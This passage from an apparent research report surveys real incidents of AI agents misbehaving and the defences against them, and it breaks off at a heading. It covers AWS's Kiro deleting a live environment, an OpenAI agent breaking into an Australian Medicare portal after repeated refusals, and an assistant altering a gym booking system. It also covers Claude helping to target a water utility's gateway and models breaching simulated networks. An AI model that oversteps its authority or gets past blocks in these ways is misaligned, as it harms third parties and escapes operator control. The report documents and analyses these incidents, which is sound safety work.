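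That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it doesn't show steady progress. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newest models, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models.

The absolute rates are also hard to interpret. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates. The newest models caused severe harm only when they had said that the environment was fake, and in these tests they were right. A model that behaved badly only in simulations would be harmless, but the July incident shows what can happen when a model is wrong about whether its environment is real.

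Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behavior, but it now considers leaving some tasks out of the final version's training a mistake that probably contributed. These tasks were impossible to complete honestly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, adding more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning.

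The safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three of the incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The company has since told outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to check that a task can be solved before running it. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. Mythos 5 had received a false claim of this kind.

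### How far a bad release can spread

The 15 known installations of the malicious package all seem to have come from scanners. Hakan, the journalist who checked the logs, noted that a well-known package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads on the day of the incident. If 1% of those had gone to the malicious package by mistake, it could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials within a day, but the 1% is only an assumption. A new package from an unknown author starts with almost no users. Its spread depends on people installing it by mistake, and security companies usually find it first.

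An attacker who takes over a package that people already use doesn't have to wait for it to gain users. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack in which intruders used a credential obtained through another compromised tool to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to AI models. People and their automated systems downloaded the releases more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were available. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and so took the newest version automatically.

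Such an attack can also spread to other packages. The malicious releases collected credentials from the computers that installed them, and attackers can use some developers' credentials to compromise other packages those developers publish. Shai-Hulud, a piece of malicious software, spread this way through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It compromised more than 1,000 packages in 2025, according to figures from the security company ReversingLabs reported in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

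The best measure of what a trusted vendor's channel can reach is an accident at the American security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows, and computers that received the update crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike had a tool for checking such updates, but a bug in the tool let this one through. The company then sent it to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

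CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, slightly longer than the Mythos 5 package was available. Yet the update disabled more than 500,000 times as many computers as had installed the package. Speed of removal explains almost none of this difference. CrowdStrike's customers had already given its software deep access to their machines and allowed it to update itself. Some had set it to delay new versions of the program, but that setting didn't cover this type of update.

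The damage was also slow to undo because crashed computers often couldn't download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company has since begun releasing updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and has given customers more control over when they receive this type of update.

The outage shows how much leverage someone who controlled CrowdStrike's release process would have had, but not how hard it would be to gain that control. CrowdStrike's own staff sent the update, just as Knight Capital's router already had access to the stock market. An outside agent would have to get past the company's defences and then its release checks. A release that quietly copied passwords would have been harder to notice than the outage, and might have stayed available for longer than the faulty update's 78 minutes.

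Mythos 5 used the distribution channel with the easiest access and the least reach. The more serious case for threat models is an agent that has or finds a legitimate credential for publishing a popular package. AI agents already do much of their work in software development, and a developer may give an agent such a credential to save time.

### How well registries catch malware

PyPI relies mainly on finding malicious packages quickly after publication. Outside researchers scan new releases and report suspicious ones, and administrators remove them. PyPI introduced quarantine around August 2024. By then, the time malware stayed available had fallen from months or days to hours or minutes (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, the registry handled more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025).

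These are good results for an organisation with one full-time safety employee, a few volunteer administrators and, by Larson's count, more than 900 new projects a day. But the times cover only PyPI's handling of a report, not the period before anyone noticed the problem. With LiteLLM, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantine took another 1 hour and 12 minutes. PyPI comfortably met its four-hour mark, but the release still had 119,000 downloads. Four hours is probably fast enough for an obscure package but far too slow for one that people install hundreds of times a minute.

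Automatic quarantine doesn't always help much, because it has to wait for reports. It removed malicious releases of telnyx, another established package, once enough trusted reporters had flagged them, without waiting for an administrator. But the first report took an hour and three-quarters to arrive, and the releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's.

It's unclear whether the problem is growing. ReversingLabs detected 891 instances of malware on PyPI in 2025, down 43% from 1,575 in 2024. Larson counted more than 2,800 malware reports in roughly the year to mid-2026, which suggests no such decline, but reports aren't equivalent to detections because several people may report the same package. LiteLLM alone drew 13 reports. Attackers also seem to be moving from new packages to established ones, so fewer attacks could still do more harm.

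Other defences limit what an intruder can do with a stolen credential. PyPI encourages Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire soon after use. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that more than 20% of uploads use it, so most still don't. PyPI also now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, which stops an intruder from adding malware to a version that people have trusted for years.

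Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. Some installers now offer a "cooldown", a setting that ignores any release younger than, say, three days. Even a one-day delay would have protected developers from the Mythos 5 package and from the malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to let those through separately. Malware would probably still be discovered if every user waited, because the systems that installed the Mythos 5 package straight away were apparently all malware scanners.

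## Agents on routine tasks in the AWS outage and the Australian portal breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and published malware on PyPI were taking hacking tests, so attacking something was part of the assignment. Other agents have caused trouble during ordinary office work. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reportedly deleted a live system while making a routine fix. It already had the access it used. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past a series of refusals to break into an Australian government website.

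### The AWS outage of December 2025

The Financial Times first reported the outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

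The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. Amazon says the interruption affected only this service, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a repost of an article in The Verge, places the outage in parts of mainland China. Customers there could not see their spending in Cost Explorer for half a day, but their programs and data were unaffected.

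Amazon accepts that the interruption happened but disputes the cause. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper also reported (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that staff treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also went ahead without the usual approval from a second person.

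These accounts are compatible. The faulty permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon denies that AI was at fault, but part of its remedy was to make human peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the second approval had been customary but not enforced.

Employees also told the Financial Times about an incident involving a different Amazon coding assistant. Amazon first said it had not affected any customer-facing service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident disrupted only internal systems.

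It's unclear whether Kiro was a rogue agent. Kiro exceeded its authority if the engineer asked for a small repair, but if the engineer left the method up to Kiro, it made a bad decision within its authority. The instructions and activity logs would probably show which happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage, but the public debate relies on the company's short statement and accounts from anonymous employees.

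It is also unclear how much leverage Kiro had. Amazon lists the services that kept running, which indicates how much leverage Kiro used, but doesn't say what else the engineer's permissions would have let it delete.

### The Australian Medicare portal in June 2026

The government agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach at a press conference on 24 September. According to the transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026), OpenAI's research team had used an internal model on 18 June for online research into public spending on medicines. When the agent was repeatedly blocked, it looked for ways around the blocks.

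Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When this failed, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

The agent ran commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up lasting access. The government also saw no sign that the agency's wider network had been compromised. The information the agent took has since become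 public, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Accounts of the other targets are less clear. Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that the agent may have compromised three more government systems. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says more firmly that the agent "reached" four systems in all, but "reached" could include a failed attempt like the one at the Institute.

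In November, Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor" (quoted in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He added that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. His assessment seems right on the evidence so far. An agent that can write files to a server and run instructions on it has more leverage than this one used, but this server was used to publish statistics.

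The agent's task is more worrying than the damage it did, because nobody had asked it to hack anything, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later. But like them, it was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so the breach is weak evidence of how a customer's agent would behave.

### The 84 days before Australia knew

OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach for up to 55 of those days. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, 29 days before OpenAI notified the agency, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

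OpenAI sent the notice by e-mail to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the e-mail was sent.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which agencies had designed and tested for malicious attacks. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical fault. The review concluded that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than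 for what it showed about Australia's preparedness.

Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. It remains unclear whether the June breach broke any existing law. A duty to report quickly would have shortened the 29 days between the company noticing the breach and reporting it, but not the 55 days before the company noticed.

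### OpenAI's other published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

Several known cases from those months follow the same pattern as the Medicare breach. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on at least four, all of which OpenAI confirmed. In each, an agent collecting data had trouble getting it from a website and resorted to hacking techniques. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight, identified three of them, which targeted an Australian government health website, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a public statistics site. Transluce found only a few attempts against each and no evidence that any had succeeded.

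Milder versions of this behavior seem to be much more common. Transluce also released records of tens of thousands of queries, apparently from AI agents, that used an outside service to avoid websites' access restrictions. The queries date from 6 March to 16 September 2026. In the March case, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried a more elaborate method each time one failed. Getting around a restriction is not necessarily a break-in, but the agents in the more serious cases also kept trying after they were first refused.

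The number 19 is tiny compared with billions of runs, but it can't be turned into a rate because it counts only what OpenAI found and chose to publish. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways". It also said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework of its own. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

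Agents have also exceeded their instructions on everyday tasks. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), discussed an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The harm was trivial, but it affected a stranger, and the user had never approved it.

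METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived people in some way. The list covers only deliberate acts, so the AWS outage would belong on it only if Kiro knew that the engineer did not want the environment deleted.

### Does authorised access matter more than break-ins?

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) compares two threat models. In one, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources by itself. In the other, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately and the agent then goes beyond what its operators intended. The paper recommends prioritising detection of the deployed agent because this threat requires only abilities that AI systems already have, and it cites the AWS outage as an example.

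The argument explains the outage well, because Kiro got access without any effort. An agent with a valid credential also doesn't set off the alarms companies built to catch intruders. Drawing on 14 interviews with experts, Bollinger and colleagues add that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to delegate.

Public cases probably understate the problem, because an operator can keep quiet when an agent damages the operator's own systems. The AWS outage became widely known only because employees talked to a newspaper. A break-in is harder to hide because it has a victim outside the company, who may discover it or have to be told.

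The argument works less well for the Medicare breach. The agent was doing ordinary work, but it reached parts of the portal that nobody had given it access to. Giving it fewer credentials would not have stopped it, because it didn't use any. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent will stay within its permissions just because its task is routine.

The claim that the deployed agent is the nearer-term threat has also weakened quickly. In a paper published on 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities an escaping agent would need, though they thought the gap was narrowing rapidly. Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents did not set themselves up independently of OpenAI, so the gap hasn't closed, but break-ins by agents no longer look like the more distant threat.

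Mistakes with authorised access may well be more common than break-ins, since far more agents do office work than take hacking tests. But an agent that stays within its credentials can damage only what they cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got much further because they kept finding new credentials. The AWS outage is also a weak example of losing control gradually, since it was sudden and over in 13 hours. It would probably count as a deviation, the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

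Amazon also objects that a careless employee with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. This is true, and serious outages don't require an AI agent. A much worse AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many customers' websites and apps offline, including ChatGPT. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software. An organisation that lets one person delete a live service without a second approval has a problem whether or not it uses AI.

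The comparison with an employee doesn't fit the Medicare breach, though. A human researcher who couldn't find figures on medicine spending would most likely have given up or written to the agency. Few would have had the skill to break into the server, and even fewer would have thought the figures justified doing so.

Many teams use Kiro, the agent in the AWS outage, so a bad habit of Kiro's can affect more systems than one employee's can. If Kiro tends to treat live systems like disposable test environments, other engineers with overly broad permissions face the same risk. One outage isn't enough evidence to tell whether Kiro has that tendency or made one bad choice.

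## Industrial control and the attempt on Monterrey's water utility

Kiro deleted a cloud environment and the agent in the Medicare portal read files on a server, so both acted only on data. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and production lines. It gives software control over equipment that can flood a street or cut off a city's heating. In January 2026, an intruder used Anthropic's Claude to explore the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems without being asked to look for one, but it could not log in. Most of the evidence for what an agent could do beyond such a gateway comes from attacks by people and from tests on simulated networks.

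### How software runs a plant

Sensors in a water system measure conditions such as the level in a tank or the pressure in a pipe. They send their readings to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that runs the same short program over and over. For example, the controller starts a pump when a tank is low and stops it when the tank is full. In one Minnesota city, controllers track water level, pressure, pump operations and equipment alarms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A controller can run without anyone watching it, and it can usually keep working if it loses contact with the rest of the plant.

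Operators supervise the controllers through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from many sites and shows them on a dashboard. Some utilities also let operators start a pump or change a target level from the same screen, and the controller then carries out the instruction.

E-mail, billing and personnel files are on a separate office network. Many utilities connect the two networks through a gateway, a server that passes data from the plant to the office and sometimes instructions the other way. This lets managers see production figures and engineers check equipment from their desks. An intruder in the office network normally has to get past the gateway to reach the plant. Some small utilities have no such barrier because they have connected controllers directly to the internet.

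### Why access to a screen may not cause damage

Some screens only display readings. Where a screen does accept instructions, the plant's safety systems may override them. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the software, and many hazardous plants have separate safety controllers that shut down the process when a reading passes a limit. But these controllers are computers too, and intruders can break into them, as they did at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Those intruders were discovered only because they made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut down the plant.

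An attacker who wants to destroy equipment also has to know how the process works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues this from the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful of the attacks reached the machinery. In one, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals.

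Help Net Security contrasts this with malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The part that spread the malware to other computers worked, but its developers had never finished the part meant to do physical damage, and a coding error made the malware delete itself. The contrast is suggestive, but the error stopped the malware before its developers' knowledge of water treatment could matter.

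Attackers need much less knowledge to disrupt a plant than to destroy its equipment. In July 2026, attackers locked American water utilities out of their controllers, which requires no understanding of water treatment. Some utilities lost water pressure, and there was flooding.

### What human attackers have done

The best-known attack on a power grid took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers had spent months inside the office networks of three regional electricity companies and had moved from there into the SCADA systems. They then used the operators' own control screens to disconnect about 30 substations. The companies discovered the intrusion only after the disconnections had begun. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to an official American account.

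The power was back within hours because workers drove to the substations and switched it on by hand. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover. The attack affected a great many people at once, but it took a lot of effort, and customers lost power only briefly.

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck the Polish energy system. Poland's national cybersecurity team, CERT Polska, reported that the targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity, and the attackers failed to interrupt the plant's heat supply. Waterfall Security, a company that sells protection for industrial networks, calls the attack a near miss "because the lights stayed on" and attributes it to the Russian state.

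The attackers disabled control equipment at Polish sites, some of it permanently. An electricity company can reconnect a substation in minutes once a worker is there, but it has to obtain and install a replacement for a ruined controller. Counting only the customers who lost power would miss this damage and make the attack look harmless. The attack also showed that controlling many small generators can have little effect, at least when the attackers don't manage to stop them generating.

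The July 2026 attacks in the United States involved far more victims, most of them small. In April, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and two other agencies had warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting OT at water systems and in some cases disrupting it (EPA, 2026). On 26 and 27 July, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Georgia, the Clayton County Water Authority told customers to boil their water, then lifted the advice within a few hours after tests showed the supply was safe.

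SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in at least 12 states that month. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. But the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions the flooding and warns that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that some treatment plants in Minnesota shut down temporarily. These effects may not be significant nationally, but they would matter to the affected towns.

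When PBS published *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, the authorities had not officially blamed anyone, though a former FBI official told PBS she would be "shocked if Iran wasn't behind this attack". The attackers had needed little skill to gain access. The head of intelligence at Dragos, an industrial security company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the utilities were "very low-hanging fruit".

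Most of the Minnesota utilities kept the water running by hand. Manual control works well when operators know something is wrong, as they do when they are locked out. But attackers have also tampered with controllers in ways that leave the screens looking normal, so staff who trust the screens have no reason to take over. According to a federal advisory from July, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, this had allowed systems "to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies".

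A water controller usually runs only one town's pumps or a single tank, so an attacker who wants a national effect must get into many utilities separately. One release on a package registry, by comparison, can spread to thousands of computers by itself. But the FBI and EPA point out that outside contractors often set up several utilities' networks in much the same way, so an attacker who has got into one may find the next ones easier to enter.

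### The Monterrey intrusion

The intrusion in Monterrey was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. An unidentified attacker broke into nine of them and stole large amounts of data, including civilians' records. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a collection of the attacker's materials and later asked Dragos to examine the part concerning the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these items, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

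The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program. All 49 of its modules relied on publicly known techniques, but Claude kept correcting and extending it in response to what worked. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

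After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server hosting a gateway to the industrial side, with a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. It correctly identified the gateway without any prior information about the utility's plant. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude rated the gateway as valuable because of its relevance to critical national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target.

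Claude then made two rounds of automated login attempts, which all failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT network or could see the plant's operations.

It's less clear who decided to attack the gateway. Dragos presents Claude as looking for ways in on its own, while Help Net Security says Claude identified the gateway and the attacker then told it to attack. Either way, the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems and had shown no meaningful knowledge of them.

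### What Monterrey shows about agents

A person misused Claude in this attack, so it is not evidence that an agent would attack a water plant without being prompted by someone with harmful intentions. But it is good evidence that a general-purpose model can recognise an industrial system when it comes across one, so an agent that strays into an office network may understand that it has found a way to the plant. Claude recognised the industrial system within hours of the attacker entering the network. Mapping a network and choosing targets by hand usually takes considerably longer, so defenders had less time to notice the intruder before the first attempt on the gateway.

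The case also shows how an agent can widen an attack. The attacker was after data, but Claude suggested a target with physical consequences. However, Claude had been told to find out what was valuable in a victim's network, and a gateway to the city's water system is an obvious answer. An agent with a harmless task might notice the same gateway and ignore it.

Claude could not get past the gateway's password. Nobody knows how much leverage a successful login would have given the attacker, because Dragos's account doesn't establish which equipment the web page could control or what safety systems protected it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a note from the water industry's security information-sharing body, argues that AI makes more attackers capable of targeting industrial systems, because this attacker pursued one without any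 evident expertise.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The gateway's password stopped the Monterrey attempt early, so the case provides little evidence of how far a more capable model could get. The UK AI Security Institute tests this on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of computers and services. In its earlier ranges, experts planted weaknesses that form a chain of steps from the first foothold to the final target. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete the steps without human help.

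One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the industrial range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the parts that simulate ordinary office computing. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had hardly been tested on them.

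Within weeks, the model's next version became the first to complete Cooling Tower. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed The Last Ones in six of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

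Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's, because no defenders were looking for intruders and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. An agent that does well in such a test may therefore be noisy enough to get caught in practice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate study from June, found that leading AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were unreliable. They often failed partway through long attacks, fell for decoys set up to catch intruders, and left warning signs on defended networks.

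The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, addresses part of this objection. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. A specialist security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many recommended defensive practices, and nobody deliberately planted a way in.

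OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive announced the results on 1 December and wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

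The unreliability that *AgentCyberRange* found in June was therefore much less of a limit by December, at least on this network. But several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced active defenders.

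The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, the kind that any large company has, so despite its name it isn't a power company's control network. The result is still relevant to industrial systems, because the office side is where Mythos Preview got stuck in April and where the attackers in Ukraine started. A model that can reliably take over a well-protected office network can get past one of the main obstacles between an outsider and a plant. Zero Energy wasn't built to test whether the model could then harm the plant.

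The safeguards will matter less if models without them catch up. The AI Security Institute estimated that in 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and the gap has since narrowed. If the gap stayed within that range, people could download a model that can solve Zero Energy sometime in 2027. The institute cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the leading models' most recent jumps.

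### Does AI bring new industrial capability?

Dragos concluded from Monterrey that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems and OT for operational technology). In its view, AI makes industrial systems more visible to attackers already in the office network and speeds up work they could have done anyway. Dragos also said it had not seen AI autonomously compromising and disrupting infrastructure in any real attack on industrial systems. This conclusion is more credible because Dragos sells industrial security and would gain from a more alarming one.

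The NCSC has said much the same about cyberattacks in general. It reports many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but says none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the danger to scale, because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses far faster (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

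These statements are consistent with the institute's results, because Dragos and the NCSC describe what attackers have been doing, while the institute tests what models can do. Real attackers may lag behind because they use cheaper models, face safeguards or don't need anything better. Dragos's conclusion is a fair description of the Monterrey attack but a poor guide to what the strongest models could do now. Dragos published it in early May, before anyone had reported that a model could complete Cooling Tower and well before the Astra models existed.

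The Zero Energy results also weaken the idea that AI only repeats known techniques faster. The institute says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In November, before these results, it had forecast that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*). However, all this concerns getting into networks, so Dragos could still be right that AI adds nothing new once an attacker is inside a plant.

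Even if Dragos is right, that is only limited reassurance, because attackers have succeeded without new techniques. The people who disrupted American water systems in July used simple methods against poorly protected equipment. An agent that could only do the same, but to many utilities at once, would have considerably more leverage than any one of those intrusions gave.

Process knowledge may be the more lasting barrier. Claude recognised a type of system, which is far from knowing what would damage a particular plant, as the intruder at the Israeli food producer needed to. Help Net Security therefore overstates what happened when it argues that Claude, by explaining the significance of the gateway, supplied "exactly the ingredient" that attackers have lacked. Models are trained on a lot of engineering text, but much of what matters at a plant is local, such as which pump feeds which tank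 and what the staff do when a reading looks odd.

There is some evidence that models can act on industrial systems when people supply the tools. Anthropic describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude imitate attackers on a physical model of a water treatment plant to test its defences. They gave Claude ready-made tools for acting on the network, so the exercise doesn't show what it would have managed alone. The Cooling Tower simulation comes closer to testing that, but an agent can complete its seven steps without facing a real plant's safety systems or an operator who notices that the pumps sound wrong.

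## Payment systems and what has stopped unauthorised transfers

Payment orders look much alike from one bank to the next, whereas damaging a water plant takes some knowledge of that plant. The money moved can also buy many things. A payment rail is a network that moves money between accounts, such as a card scheme, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. Companies are now building ways for AI agents to use these rails, though agents still spend very little. The best evidence of what can stop an unauthorised transfer comes from a theft by people in February 2016. Thieves with a valid credential ordered transfers of about $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank, and the bank lost $81 million.

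### How cards, bank transfers and blockchains move money

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the card details and the amount through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough money or credit, and that the purchase doesn't look fraudulent. It then authorises or refuses the payment, usually within seconds. Clearing happens later, when the shop submits its completed sales and the network works out what each bank owes. The banks then settle by paying each other, typically a day or two after the purchase. Customers can often dispute a card payment for months. If a dispute succeeds, the customer's bank takes the money back from the shop's bank through a chargeback.

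In a bank transfer, the payer's bank checks the customer's login and authorises the order. A clearing system passes the order to the recipient's bank, and the two banks settle through accounts they hold at a central bank or with each other. This takes seconds on an instant payment system and can take days across borders, where the money may pass through intermediaries called correspondent banks. Transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. Once the money has arrived, the payer's bank generally has to ask for it back, and the recipient may already have moved it.

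A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The payer signs an order with a private key, a secret number that controls the account. The computers check the signature and the balance, then add the payment to the ledger, often within seconds or minutes. This single process covers authorisation, clearing and settlement. No bank can reverse the payment afterwards, but some issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze their tokens.

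Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. A blockchain payment requires only the key, so any person or program that has the key can spend the money. Companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money usually have to check identities, but those checks happen before or after the payment.

### How agents get permission to spend

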